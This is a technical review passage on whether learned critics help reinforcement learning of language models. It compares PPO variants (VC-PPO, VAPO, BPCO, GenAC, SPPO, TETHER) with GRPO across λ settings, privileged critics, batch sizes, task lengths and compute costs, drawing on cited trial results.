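An inaccurate critic can still be useful. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that the critic for a simulated walking robot was off by about 50% and reduced the variance of the gradient much less than the true values would have. Yet agents trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward than those trained with the critic. Dropping the critic is a milder change for language models, because they still have a group average as the baseline.

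A baseline can also help without lowering variance. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analysed natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each update according to how it changes the policy's probabilities. The variance of the estimates was unbounded with or without a value baseline, but the baseline still guaranteed progress towards the best policy because it made the updates less aggressive. Explained variance would not reflect this benefit. It also leaves out the gradients that multiply the advantages.

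An accurate critic can also add little when answers are easy to sample. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave PPO a pretrained critic that could see the reference answer and a worked solution to each mathematics problem. At larger batch sizes, GRPO still matched PPO with light bootstrapping. Short answers take little compute to sample in bulk, and a large batch averages out much of the noise that a good critic would have removed.

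## Trials that change one part of the critic at a time

Critics may have predicted poorly because developers set them up badly. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) argued this in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, which studies long chains of thought (CoT), the working a model writes before its answer. In their runs, PPO failed on such tasks while GRPO succeeded, and they blamed the critic's starting point and the choice of λ. Researchers can test this explanation by changing one setting and holding the rest of the training fixed. Most trials of this kind use single-turn mathematics problems with verifiable rewards.

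### PPO with λ at 0.95 and at 1

The best-known comparison is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the reasoning model that did much to popularise critic-free training. It reports a test of PPO and GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a 16-billion-parameter model that uses 2.4 billion parameters for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, but came close to it with λ at 1.

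This suggests that most of the problem comes from bootstrapping, which PPO does not use at λ = 1. DeepSeek still chose GRPO, because PPO needed a second network and extra tuning to reach about the same result.

*DeepSeek-R1* also argues that long reasoning is especially hard for a critic, because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. This limits how much a critic can help, but it doesn't explain why a critic would do harm. If the model usually corrects its early mistakes, making one barely changes its true chance of success, so a perfect critic's prediction would stay close to the prompt's average success rate.

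Other groups got better results from PPO at λ = 1. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used plain PPO with no KL penalty, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model as one of DeepSeek's runs. Its model scored higher than DeepSeek's on AIME 2024 and two other benchmarks after a tenth as many training steps. However, the two projects trained on different data, so the gap is only weak evidence about the critic. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, reports that PPO at λ = 1 clearly beat both REINFORCE++ and GRPO in a direct comparison by the Logic-RL project, and that GRPO came last.

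### Preparing the critic before training

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance identified two faults in the usual set-up. First, the critic normally starts as a copy of a reward model, which was trained to score only finished answers and tends to score unfinished ones low. The critic's predictions therefore rise as an answer goes on, even if the reasoning is poor. If they rise by a steady $c$ per token, GAE at λ = 0.95 gives tokens far from the end an advantage of about $20c$, whether the answer is right or wrong.

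In their runs, the earliest tokens had the most inflated advantages, answers became much shorter, and accuracy fell. To fix this, they added value pretraining, in which they froze the policy and trained the critic on the policy's answers before reinforcement learning began. Answer length then no longer collapsed. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150.

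The second fault is in the critic's training target. Many programs train the critic to predict $V(s_t) + \hat{A}_t$, computing $\hat{A}_t$ with the same λ as for the policy. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has almost no weight in this target for early tokens, so the critic learns mainly from its own later predictions. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic, which makes the target the final reward, and used a lower λ for the policy. They call the combination VC-PPO.

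They also claim that the policy can use any value function in this way without additional bias, but their derivation justifies dropping only $V(s_t)$, the baseline. The later predictions remain in the advantage and bias it unless they are accurate.

The main tests used Qwen2.5 32B, trained with a context limit of 8,000 tokens. The scores date from early 2025 and are now useful only for comparing set-ups.

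| Set-up | λ for the critic's target | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| Pretrained critic | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| Pretrained critic | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| Pretrained critic | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| Pretrained critic | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8% |

With a better-prepared critic, PPO no longer failed and could beat GRPO. The 41.3% result came from training with the policy's λ at 0.95, where the updates for all but the last tokens rely almost entirely on the critic. The critic's predictions must therefore have been good enough to guide most of the answer.

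It's less clear how much each repair contributed. Yuan and colleagues say that both are essential, but they give no score for a critic with the new target and no pretraining. Their score for VC-PPO without separate values of λ matches the λ = 1 row above on both AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the two are probably the same run. If so, the 12-point gap between that run and full VC-PPO measures the benefit of light bootstrapping in the policy's update, not the effect of the critic's target.

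With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%. ByteDance's GRPO run may have been weak, because DeepSeek had reported 47.0% for the same base model, though with different training data. VC-PPO and GRPO were about level on GPQA and on programming problems.

### Values of λ just below 1

The same λ has very different effects on short and long answers. At λ = 0.99, the first token of a 100-token answer keeps 37% of the weight on the real reward, but the first token of a 1,000-token answer keeps only 0.004%. *VAPO* (2025) therefore adjusts λ to the length of each answer. One form of the rule, for an answer of $L$ tokens, is

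$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The first token then keeps a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length. With $\alpha = 0.4$, λ is 0.9975 for 1,000 tokens and 0.99975 for 10,000, and the weight is 8% in both cases.

*VAPO* combined this rule with group sampling, changes to clipping, extra training on the policy's own successes, and the two repairs from VC-PPO. Its overall results therefore can't show what the rule contributed.

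Venkatraman and colleagues changed only λ. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly raised the policy's rewards. In the longest answers, this change reduced the weight on the reward at the first token to 40%. They point out that earlier studies mostly compared λ = 1 with much lower values, such as 0.95, and could easily have missed this narrow range.

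Yuan and colleagues also found that a λ slightly below 1 was best for the policy, but values as low as 0.95 still worked well for them. The difference may come from the critics, since Venkatraman and colleagues gave theirs only 20 updates before reinforcement learning began. Training can rely less on bootstrapping when the critic is less accurate.

### Building a stable recipe step by step

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) started from a standard PPO program and changed one component at a time. The experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A sound training method should reach nearly 100% reward on such a small set, so a failure would point to a fault in the method. Each row of the table keeps the changes above it.

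| Change | Policy's λ | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 1 | Rises, then collapses |
| New clipping rule | 1 | Stable |
| No further change | 0.99 | Unstable again |
| Predictions limited to the range of possible rewards | 0.99 | Approaches 100% |
| Critic trained on the final reward | 0.99 | Steadier and faster |
| No normalisation of advantages | 0.99 | About the same |
| λ adapted to length, α = 0.4 | Varies | Faster than λ = 1, slower than λ = 0.99 |

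The new clipping rule, called DPPO, limits the absolute change in a token's probability. PPO limits the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so it allows much smaller absolute changes for rare tokens than for common ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, PPO stops rewarding further increases once a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.0012, or from 0.5 to 0.6. With DPPO and an absolute limit of 0.1, the first token could rise to 0.101 and the second to 0.6.

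This step stopped the collapse without any change to the critic. GRPO uses the same ratio clipping as PPO, so some of the instability that developers blame on critics may have another cause. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping hardly mattered, but they trained their models on human preferences, and the answers were much shorter.

Qi and colleagues then lowered λ to 0.99 so that errors in the critic would affect the policy more. Rewards were 0 or 1, but the critic's usual output layer can produce any number, and it did predict values outside that range. They passed the output through an arctangent function to keep every prediction between 0 and 1.

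Training the critic on the final reward, as in VC-PPO, also showed that explained variance can be misleading. With the old target, explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. That target was built largely from the critic's own earlier outputs, so the critic could easily predict it even if those outputs were wrong. Explained variance is a useful warning only if developers compute it from the actual rewards.

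Many PPO programs also normalise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This becomes a problem once the policy answers nearly all of its training questions correctly. Suppose 99% of answers are correct and the critic predicts 0.99 everywhere. The raw advantages are +0.01 and −0.99, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so normalising makes the updates about ten times larger when they should be shrinking. Removing this step hardly changed the training reward, but it kept the advantages small.

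Because each change was added to the earlier ones, the trial doesn't show whether the later ones would help without the new clipping rule. Qi and colleagues did remove two of the changes from a larger run, on about 40,000 problems. Training reward rose more slowly without the limit on predictions, while restoring normalisation did only modest harm.

They then compared the full recipe, BPCO, with Dr. GRPO at equal numbers of rollouts. Both used the new clipping rule, which removes one of the usual confounds. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 answers per prompt, and BPCO sampled one. On the 40,000 problems, BPCO reached a higher training reward and higher held-out scores. In a test where another language model graded open-ended answers against a list of criteria, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

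Although rollouts were matched, BPCO also trained on 16 times as many different prompts in each update, and that variety could have helped even with a mediocre critic. A critic-free method with one answer per prompt, such as REINFORCE++, would have been a useful third arm.

### Showing the critic the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Qi and colleagues gave the critic the reference answer to each problem in some runs, and Venkatraman and colleagues focused on such privileged critics.

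The extra information adds no bias if, as required earlier, it is independent of the current token given the text so far. A checker's later comments on the answer don't meet this condition, and neither does the answer's reward. A critic given the reward could predict it perfectly, but then every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

This guarantee applies at λ = 1. With bootstrapping, a privileged critic's errors bias the update just as an ordinary critic's do.

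A reference answer makes prediction easier for a real critic network, which no longer has to solve the problem to judge a partial solution. A perfect critic would gain nothing from the reference, because the problem already determines the answer.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with four-billion-parameter models and λ = 1, so the critic could help only by reducing variance. In CodeIO, the policy predicts a program's output from its input, or the reverse. In their version of Sudoku, the policy fills in one cell per turn. The last three columns compare each method's final training reward with that of the group mean.

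| Task | Extra information | Ordinary critic | Privileged critic | TETHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, groups of 8 | Reference answer | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| CodeIO, groups of 4 | The other three answers and their rewards | Slightly lower | Higher | About equal |
| Sudoku, groups of 4 | The solved grid | Lower | Higher | Lower |

A partly filled Sudoku grid may look fine and still have no solution, so an ordinary critic has to work out much of the puzzle to predict success. A critic that is given the solved grid only has to compare the two grids. Privileged information improved both explained variance and reward more on Sudoku than on the other tasks. The CodeIO result may be the most widely useful, because the critic there needs no reference answer and any method that samples groups already produces the extra information.

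Giving the critic more information did not always improve the policy. In Qi and colleagues' runs on 40,000 problems, showing the critic the reference answer sped up training. Official solutions also helped a little, though only 7,300 problems had them. In the test with graded open-ended answers, showing the critic the grading criteria raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

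### Mixing the critic with the group mean

TETHER, Venkatraman and colleagues' other method, needs no privileged information beyond the group's rewards. Its baseline is a weighted average of RLOO's baseline and an ordinary critic's prediction:

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,b^{\text{RLOO}} + \rho\,V(s_t)$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, so early updates use only the group's rewards. After each batch, the program finds the $\rho$ that would have predicted the rewards best, averages it with earlier estimates and uses the average for the next batch. Using that average on the same batch would make each answer's baseline depend on that answer's own reward, which could bias the update.

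TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all three tasks in the table and on MiniF2F, a set of competition theorems for which the policy writes computer-checked proofs. It also beat the group mean on MiniF2F. On Sudoku, it closed much of the gap between the ordinary critic and the group mean, but the group mean still did best.

Oddly, $\rho$ settled at its highest value on Sudoku, so the critic eventually predicted rewards well on the task where it had done the most harm. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poor critic early in training slows the policy's first gains, and that this delay compounds. Pan and colleagues had seen a similar early problem in Sokoban.

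Early damage can't be the whole explanation, because TETHER began with the group's rewards and still fell short. Using a single $\rho$ for every position may also matter. Success is easy to predict when the grid is nearly full and hard at the start, so the fitted weight may give the critic too much influence during the opening moves. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest a separate weight for each part of the answer, but leave testing it to future work.

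### A stronger critic or a simpler task

Larger ordinary critics had proved no more accurate, so Shan and colleagues tried a critic that reasons in text. Their method, GenAC, divides each answer into segments of about 120 tokens. For each partial answer, the critic writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and then scores the chance of success from 0 to 10.

The critic's prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the chance of success depends on which model is solving the problem. Even with this information, GPT-5, without training for this task, had a mean squared error of 0.129. An eight-billion-parameter critic reached 0.051 after training. It first imitated GPT-5's assessments, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(R-v)^2$, where $v$ is its prediction. On average, this reward is highest when $v$ equals the true chance of success.

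The reasoning critic was also better at choosing between possible next segments. It picked the best of two 71% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary critic, and the best of eight 33% of the time, compared with 20%.

The policy improved less than the critic did. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for an eight-billion-parameter policy.

| Method | Runs | Average accuracy | Range |
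|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3 | 50.0% | 49.5–50.2% |
| VC-PPO | 3 | 50.9% | 50.4–51.2% |
| GenAC | 1 | 51.9% | – |

GenAC's single run beat the best VC-PPO run by 0.7 points, which is suggestive but needs repeating. The listed settings have λ = 1 throughout, so this version of VC-PPO lacked the light bootstrapping that had helped in Yuan and colleagues' trial, and GenAC used its more accurate predictions only as a baseline.

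SPPO instead gives the critic an easier job by having it judge only the prompt. When Wang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, SPPO averaged 58.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.4% for GRPO and 56.4% for PPO. With a critic of only 1.5 billion parameters, SPPO averaged 58.6% and used 12.8% less memory. Judging the difficulty of a problem seems to need a much smaller network than solving it.

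The predictions were still rough. Across 200 problems, their correlation with the policy's measured success rate was 0.64. The critic predicted about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved and about 0.8 for those it almost always solved. These predictions were still a good enough baseline to match GRPO, so estimating a problem's difficulty more precisely may not have been the best way to improve these runs.

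SPPO also trained its critic with a classification loss. When Wang and colleagues used the same loss in ordinary PPO, PPO still became unstable, so the loss alone does not explain SPPO's advantage. This result fits the evidence that predictions within an answer can add more noise than they remove. But the comparison was not perfectly controlled, because at 1.5 billion parameters the published commands give PPO's critic twice the learning rate of SPPO's and a warm-up period that SPPO's critic did not have.

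### Equal rollouts, unequal compute

A comparison can give each method the same number of rollouts and still let the critic-based method use far more computation. Shan and colleagues estimated each method's computation from the number of arithmetic operations. With an ordinary critic the same size as the policy, each training step takes about 1.8 times as much computation as a GRPO step with the same rollouts. GenAC's steps take about 3.8 times as much as GRPO's, and its whole run, including pretraining, takes about 4.5 times as much. All the methods in that trial sampled eight answers per prompt, so the critics did not reduce the amount of sampling.

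The hardware in Venkatraman and colleagues' trial shows a similar gap.

| Task | GPUs with the group mean | GPUs with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 16 | 32 |
| CodeIO | 24 | 40 |
| Sudoku | 32 | 48 |

They matched the number of rollouts but acknowledge that they did not match compute exactly. With the additional GPUs, the group-mean runs could have sampled and trained on more answers. Qi and colleagues note the same limitation in their comparison with Dr. GRPO.

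Evidence from large models is also limited. Venkatraman and colleagues used two or three random seeds and no model above four billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues trained models with up to 30 billion parameters, but those models use only about three billion for each token.

Wang and colleagues' trial had the opposite imbalance. Their commands gave GRPO eight answers per prompt and SPPO one, with the same number of prompts per update. SPPO therefore matched GRPO with an eighth as many answers, and they report that it reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast. Part of that speed comes from sampling fewer answers, which does not require a critic. ReMax, which uses two answers per prompt and no critic, averaged 57.1% on the seven-billion-parameter model, one point below SPPO with a critic of the same size.

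## Trials that vary batch size, task length and reliance on the critic

Most of the comparisons so far used a single batch size (the number of rollouts per policy update), and that choice can determine which method does better. A larger batch averages out noise, which is GRPO's main weakness, but it can't remove the bias from bootstrapping with an imperfect critic. GRPO might therefore lose to PPO with 64 rollouts per update and beat it with 4,096.

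Wei and colleagues varied the batch size, the length of the task and the amount of bootstrapping in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective, so differences in clipping can't explain the results.

### Alignment and noise scale

Optimisers such as AdamW rescale each update, so the length of the gradient has little effect on how far the parameters move. Wei and colleagues therefore judge a gradient estimate only by its direction, using the cosine of the angle between it and the true policy gradient. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For short steps of a fixed length, the expected progress is proportional to this cosine. Ilyas and colleagues had made similar measurements on simulated robots in 2018, approximating the true gradient from about a million samples.

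Write $g$ for the true gradient and $\hat g$ for the estimate from one rollout. Two quantities describe each method:

$$c = \cos\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\, g\right), \qquad \nu = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat g)}{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\hat g] \rVert^2}$$

The alignment $c$ measures how closely the direction of the average estimate matches that of the true gradient. Dr. GRPO has an alignment of 1, because subtracting the group mean shrinks the average update without changing its direction. The noise scale $\nu$ compares the scatter of single-rollout estimates with the size of their average.

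In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) introduced the noise scale for unbiased gradients. It roughly predicted the largest efficient batch size in tasks from image recognition to the video game Dota 2. They expected the noise scale to be larger in complex reinforcement learning tasks, partly because credit assignment adds variance.

Averaging $B$ rollouts divides the variance by $B$, so the squared length of the batch estimate is, on average, $1 + \nu/B$ times that of its mean. The expected cosine is then approximately

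$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

As the batch grows, the cosine rises towards $c$ and can't go above it. Some invented numbers show what follows for PPO and GRPO.

| Rollouts per update | GRPO ($c$ = 1, $\nu$ = 2,000) | PPO, heavy bootstrapping ($c$ = 0.8, $\nu$ = 300) | PPO, light bootstrapping ($c$ = 0.98, $\nu$ = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
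| 256 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 4,096 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 65,536 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Take GRPO's alignment as 1, as in the table, and write $c$ for PPO's. Setting the two expressions equal then gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

$$B^* = \frac{c^2\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1 - c^2}$$

With heavy bootstrapping, GRPO's cosine overtakes PPO's at $(0.64 \times 2{,}000 - 300)/0.36$, or about 2,700 rollouts. With light bootstrapping, this happens at about 23,000 rollouts, and after that GRPO's cosine is never more than about 0.02 higher, so a training run might show no difference. If PPO used its critic only as a baseline, both methods would have an alignment of 1, and the less noisy one would have the higher cosine at every batch size, though its lead would shrink as the batch grew.

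### How task length can add noise

Suppose the final reward lies between 0 and 1 and the estimate uses no baseline, so that it equals $R$ times a sum of one gradient per action. Given everything that came before its action, each of these gradients averages zero, so gradients at different steps are uncorrelated and their expected squared lengths simply add up. If none of those exceeds $C$, a task of $H$ actions has

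$$\text{Var}(\hat g) \le CH, \qquad \nu \le \frac{CH}{\lVert g \rVert^2} - 1$$

A task ten times as long may therefore need a batch about ten times as large, if $C$ and the norm of the true gradient stay the same. This is only an upper limit, and it doesn't cover GRPO's group baseline or PPO's bootstrapping. If the task instead gives a reward at every step, the total reward can also grow with $H$, and the limit on the variance grows as $H^3$.

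### Three settings

| | Simulated control | Mathematics | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small two-layer network | Qwen2.5-3B Base | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| Rollouts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Random seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, in which the policy swings a pole upright and balances it, and HalfCheetah, in which it makes a two-legged robot run. In the terminal tasks, the model ran commands in a sandboxed computer, and hidden tests of the computer's final state determined the reward.

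The shared objective ignores any token whose probability is now less than half, or more than five times, what it was when the policy wrote the rollout. SAO, a recent critic-based method for agents, uses the same kind of rule. In PPO, the critic was trained on the final reward, and the policy's λ was set with *VAPO*'s rule, which adjusts λ to the length of the rollout. The trials used three values of $\alpha$ in that rule. At the start of a long rollout, the real reward has a weight of less than 0.01% when $\alpha$ is 0.1, 14% when it is 0.5 and 51% when it is 1.5.

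GRPO sampled up to 16 rollouts per prompt and PPO sampled one, so at equal batch sizes PPO saw more prompts. This difference probably matters little. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues found in *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* that most of the gradient noise in GRPO comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, and that roughly what matters is the total number of rollouts. For batches of 4,096 rollouts, Wei and colleagues found that no other group size they tried would have raised GRPO's expected cosine by more than 0.015.

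### Results in simulated control

Wei and colleagues count one method as leading when its average score is higher by more than twice the standard error of the difference. The table shows the batch size at which GRPO (in its Dr. GRPO form) began to lead, or at which PPO stopped leading.

| Task and length | Against PPO, α = 0.1 | Against PPO, α = 0.5 | Against PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
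| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | No PPO lead from 256 | PPO still leads at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |

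GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up on longer tasks, on the more complex robot, and when the method it was compared with bootstrapped less. The result for bootstrapping agrees with the formula, since light bootstrapping reduces alignment only slightly.

PPO's lasting lead on HalfCheetah probably came from a better baseline, since bootstrapping does not seem to have helped. At every batch size, PPO's scores with λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, were within 0.004 of its scores with α = 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

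That baseline had an unusual advantage because the critic received the running total of rewards, which the policy did not. The final score in these tasks is a rescaled sum of the rewards earned at each step, so halfway through an episode the baseline could include what the first half had contributed. GRPO's advantages still contained all the noise from those earlier rewards. A critic-free method could also subtract the running total, so some of PPO's lead on long control tasks may not require a learned critic. This correction is not available for mathematics problems marked only right or wrong at the end, because they have no running total.

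### Measuring the gradients

On the control tasks, Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient from about two million rollouts for each of many saved policies. They then measured $c$ and $\nu$ with batches of 65,536 and used the formula to predict the cosine at smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum.

On HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint after the start of training, and with heavy bootstrapping it fell further as training went on. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, GRPO would be the better choice at every batch size according to the formula, so the bias a critic introduces doesn't always come with less noise.

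GRPO's noise scale rose with task length, though not in proportion to it:

| Task | 5 actions | 25 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 13 | 447 | 533 |
| HalfCheetah | 144 | 1,949 | 4,032 |

These measurements support the explanation for small networks trained with very simple updates. Wei and colleagues did not measure PPO's and GRPO's alignment and noise scale in this way for language models, where AdamW and slightly off-policy data weaken the relationship between a gradient's direction and the progress it brings. The formula also describes only one update at a fixed policy, and two methods may change a policy in different ways over hundreds of updates.

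### Why other control studies disagree

*Learning Without Critics?* (De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) concluded that critics remain essential for long tasks. It compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler baselines on five control tasks, using ten seeds and a budget of one million simulator steps. PPO did substantially better than every critic-free method except on CartPole, a short pole-balancing task where PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse.

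De Oliveira and colleagues' version of GRPO had several disadvantages besides the missing critic. It assigned the same advantage to every step of an episode, although most of these tasks give rewards along the way. Its groups were eight episodes that ran in parallel from different starting positions, so a high score could reflect an easy start. It also had to wait for episodes to finish before updating. On HalfCheetah, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, it could make about 125 rounds of updates within its training budget, while PPO, which updated after every 128 steps in each of eight simulators, could make about 980. PPO can update before an episode ends because its critic estimates the rewards still to come, and de Oliveira and colleagues found this essential on HalfCheetah. This benefit of a critic is separate from reducing noise at a given batch size.

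Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Group Policy Gradient*. Their critic-free method, GPG, scores each action by the rewards that follow it, minus the average for the same time step across parallel episodes. They trained every run for 200 rounds regardless of the number of simulators, so a run with 128 simulators used 128 times as much data as a run with one.

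| Parallel simulators | HalfCheetah: GPG | HalfCheetah: PPO | LunarLander: GPG | LunarLander: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | 679 | −19 | −20 |
| 4 | 1,032 | 1,346 | 74 | 118 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 736 | 76 | 158 |
| 32 | 1,941 | 1,142 | 170 | 158 |
| 128 | 2,774 | 1,517 | 257 | 201 |

The table shows the same general pattern as Wei and colleagues' results, with PPO doing better with little data and the critic-free method doing better with a lot. But PPO's score on HalfCheetah fell by almost half when the number of simulators rose from 4 to 16, which suggests that its settings were no longer suitable. Chen and colleagues had mostly reused these settings from standard PPO.

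In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) kept PPO improving for up to a trillion simulator steps. As they added simulators, they kept the learning rate and minibatch size fixed and took more gradient steps. PPO's weak results with 128 simulators may therefore be due more to tuning than to its critic.

In *GR2PO*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each method 80 million simulator steps on two walking robots and 400 million on a humanoid. Their critic-free method also compares future rewards at the same time step.

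| Final evaluation score | Ant | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR2PO, no critic | 6,335 | 5,024 | 8,331 |
| PPO | 6,610 | 5,965 | 9,484 |

By the two-standard-error rule, PPO led on all three robots, although Wang and colleagues call their method competitive. Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they held equal. PPO tended to do better when simulator steps were limited, and GPG did better when the extra simulators it used were not counted against it. The choice of baseline also matters. On LunarLander, Chen and colleagues found that a single average for all time steps, much like the baseline de Oliveira and colleagues tested, consistently did worse than a separate average for each time step.

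### Results with language models

In mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained on 10,000 problems and tested on five benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 20.0%.

| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
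| 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

The best version of PPO beat GRPO by 2.7 points with four rollouts per update and by 1.9 points with 16. With 1,024 rollouts, GRPO beat heavily bootstrapped PPO, narrowly beat PPO with α = 1.5, and tied with PPO with α = 0.5. With 4,096, GRPO again beat heavily bootstrapped PPO but tied with the other two versions, perhaps partly because benchmark scores had stopped improving with further training. On held-out problems from the training collection, scores kept rising between 1,024 and 4,096 rollouts, and PPO with α = 1.5 finished at 57.5%, compared with 56.8% for GRPO.

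The terminal results are averages over two benchmarks, on which the model scored 18.0% before training.

| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO's largest lead over GRPO on the benchmarks was 5.9 points, with α = 1.5 and 512 rollouts. That result is less reliable than it looks, because the same run led by only 0.8 points on 500 held-out tasks from the training collection. PPO's lead with α = 0.5 is more convincing because it was similar on the benchmarks (4.6 points) and the held-out tasks (5.1 points). Each method had only one training run at each batch size, and another run could have ended several points away. The reported errors cover only the variation from repeated testing of the finished model.

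GRPO needed a larger batch to catch up with critic-based training on terminal tasks than in mathematics, just as it had on longer control tasks than on shorter ones. But the two language settings also differ in model, data and training schedule, so they don't isolate the effect of task length. Each setting used only one starting model, and nobody knows how a larger policy or critic would change the batch size at which GRPO catches up.

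All the main PPO runs used privileged critics. In mathematics, Wei and colleagues also trained an ordinary critic with α = 1.5, and average benchmark accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. At the last token, the privileged critic had an explained variance of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary critic. Their explained variances were nearly identical near the start of an answer, where good predictions would have helped credit assignment most. They did not run this comparison on terminal tasks, where the critic could read the grading tests and the target state of the machine.

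### One learning rate for every batch size

Both language settings used the same policy learning rate at every batch size, which can make larger batches less efficient per rollout. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubled GRPO's batch from 1,024 to 2,048 rollouts without changing the learning rate, and the model needed 67% more rollouts to reach the same score. Multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt{2}$ removed the need for extra rollouts. With learning rates scaled in this way, progress per rollout stayed about the same for batches from 512 to 8,192 in GRPO and from 256 to 2,048 in PPO.

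If the learning rate should scale with the square root of the batch size, it should be four times as high at 4,096 rollouts as at 256. PPO and GRPO may both have taken steps that were too small at the largest batch sizes, which could have hidden a difference between them. Retuning the learning rate might move the crossover in either direction.

When Li and colleagues increased PPO's batch size, the policy's gradient norm shrank, as expected when a larger batch averages out more noise, but the critic's stayed nearly constant. The critic may therefore need a different batch size from the policy.

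### What the critic costs

Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU time for generating rollouts, training the policy and critic, and copying the updated policy to the machines that generate text. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update and α = 0.5 scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. With 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched both versions of PPO while using 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 rollouts had the highest average score of any run, and every run with a larger batch used more GPU time.

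These figures leave out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours for terminal tasks. All the PPO runs shared one pretrained critic, so a developer who trains many policies could divide those hours among them. Training a single policy with PPO would take about 141 GPU-hours instead of 91, still less than half of GRPO's 342.

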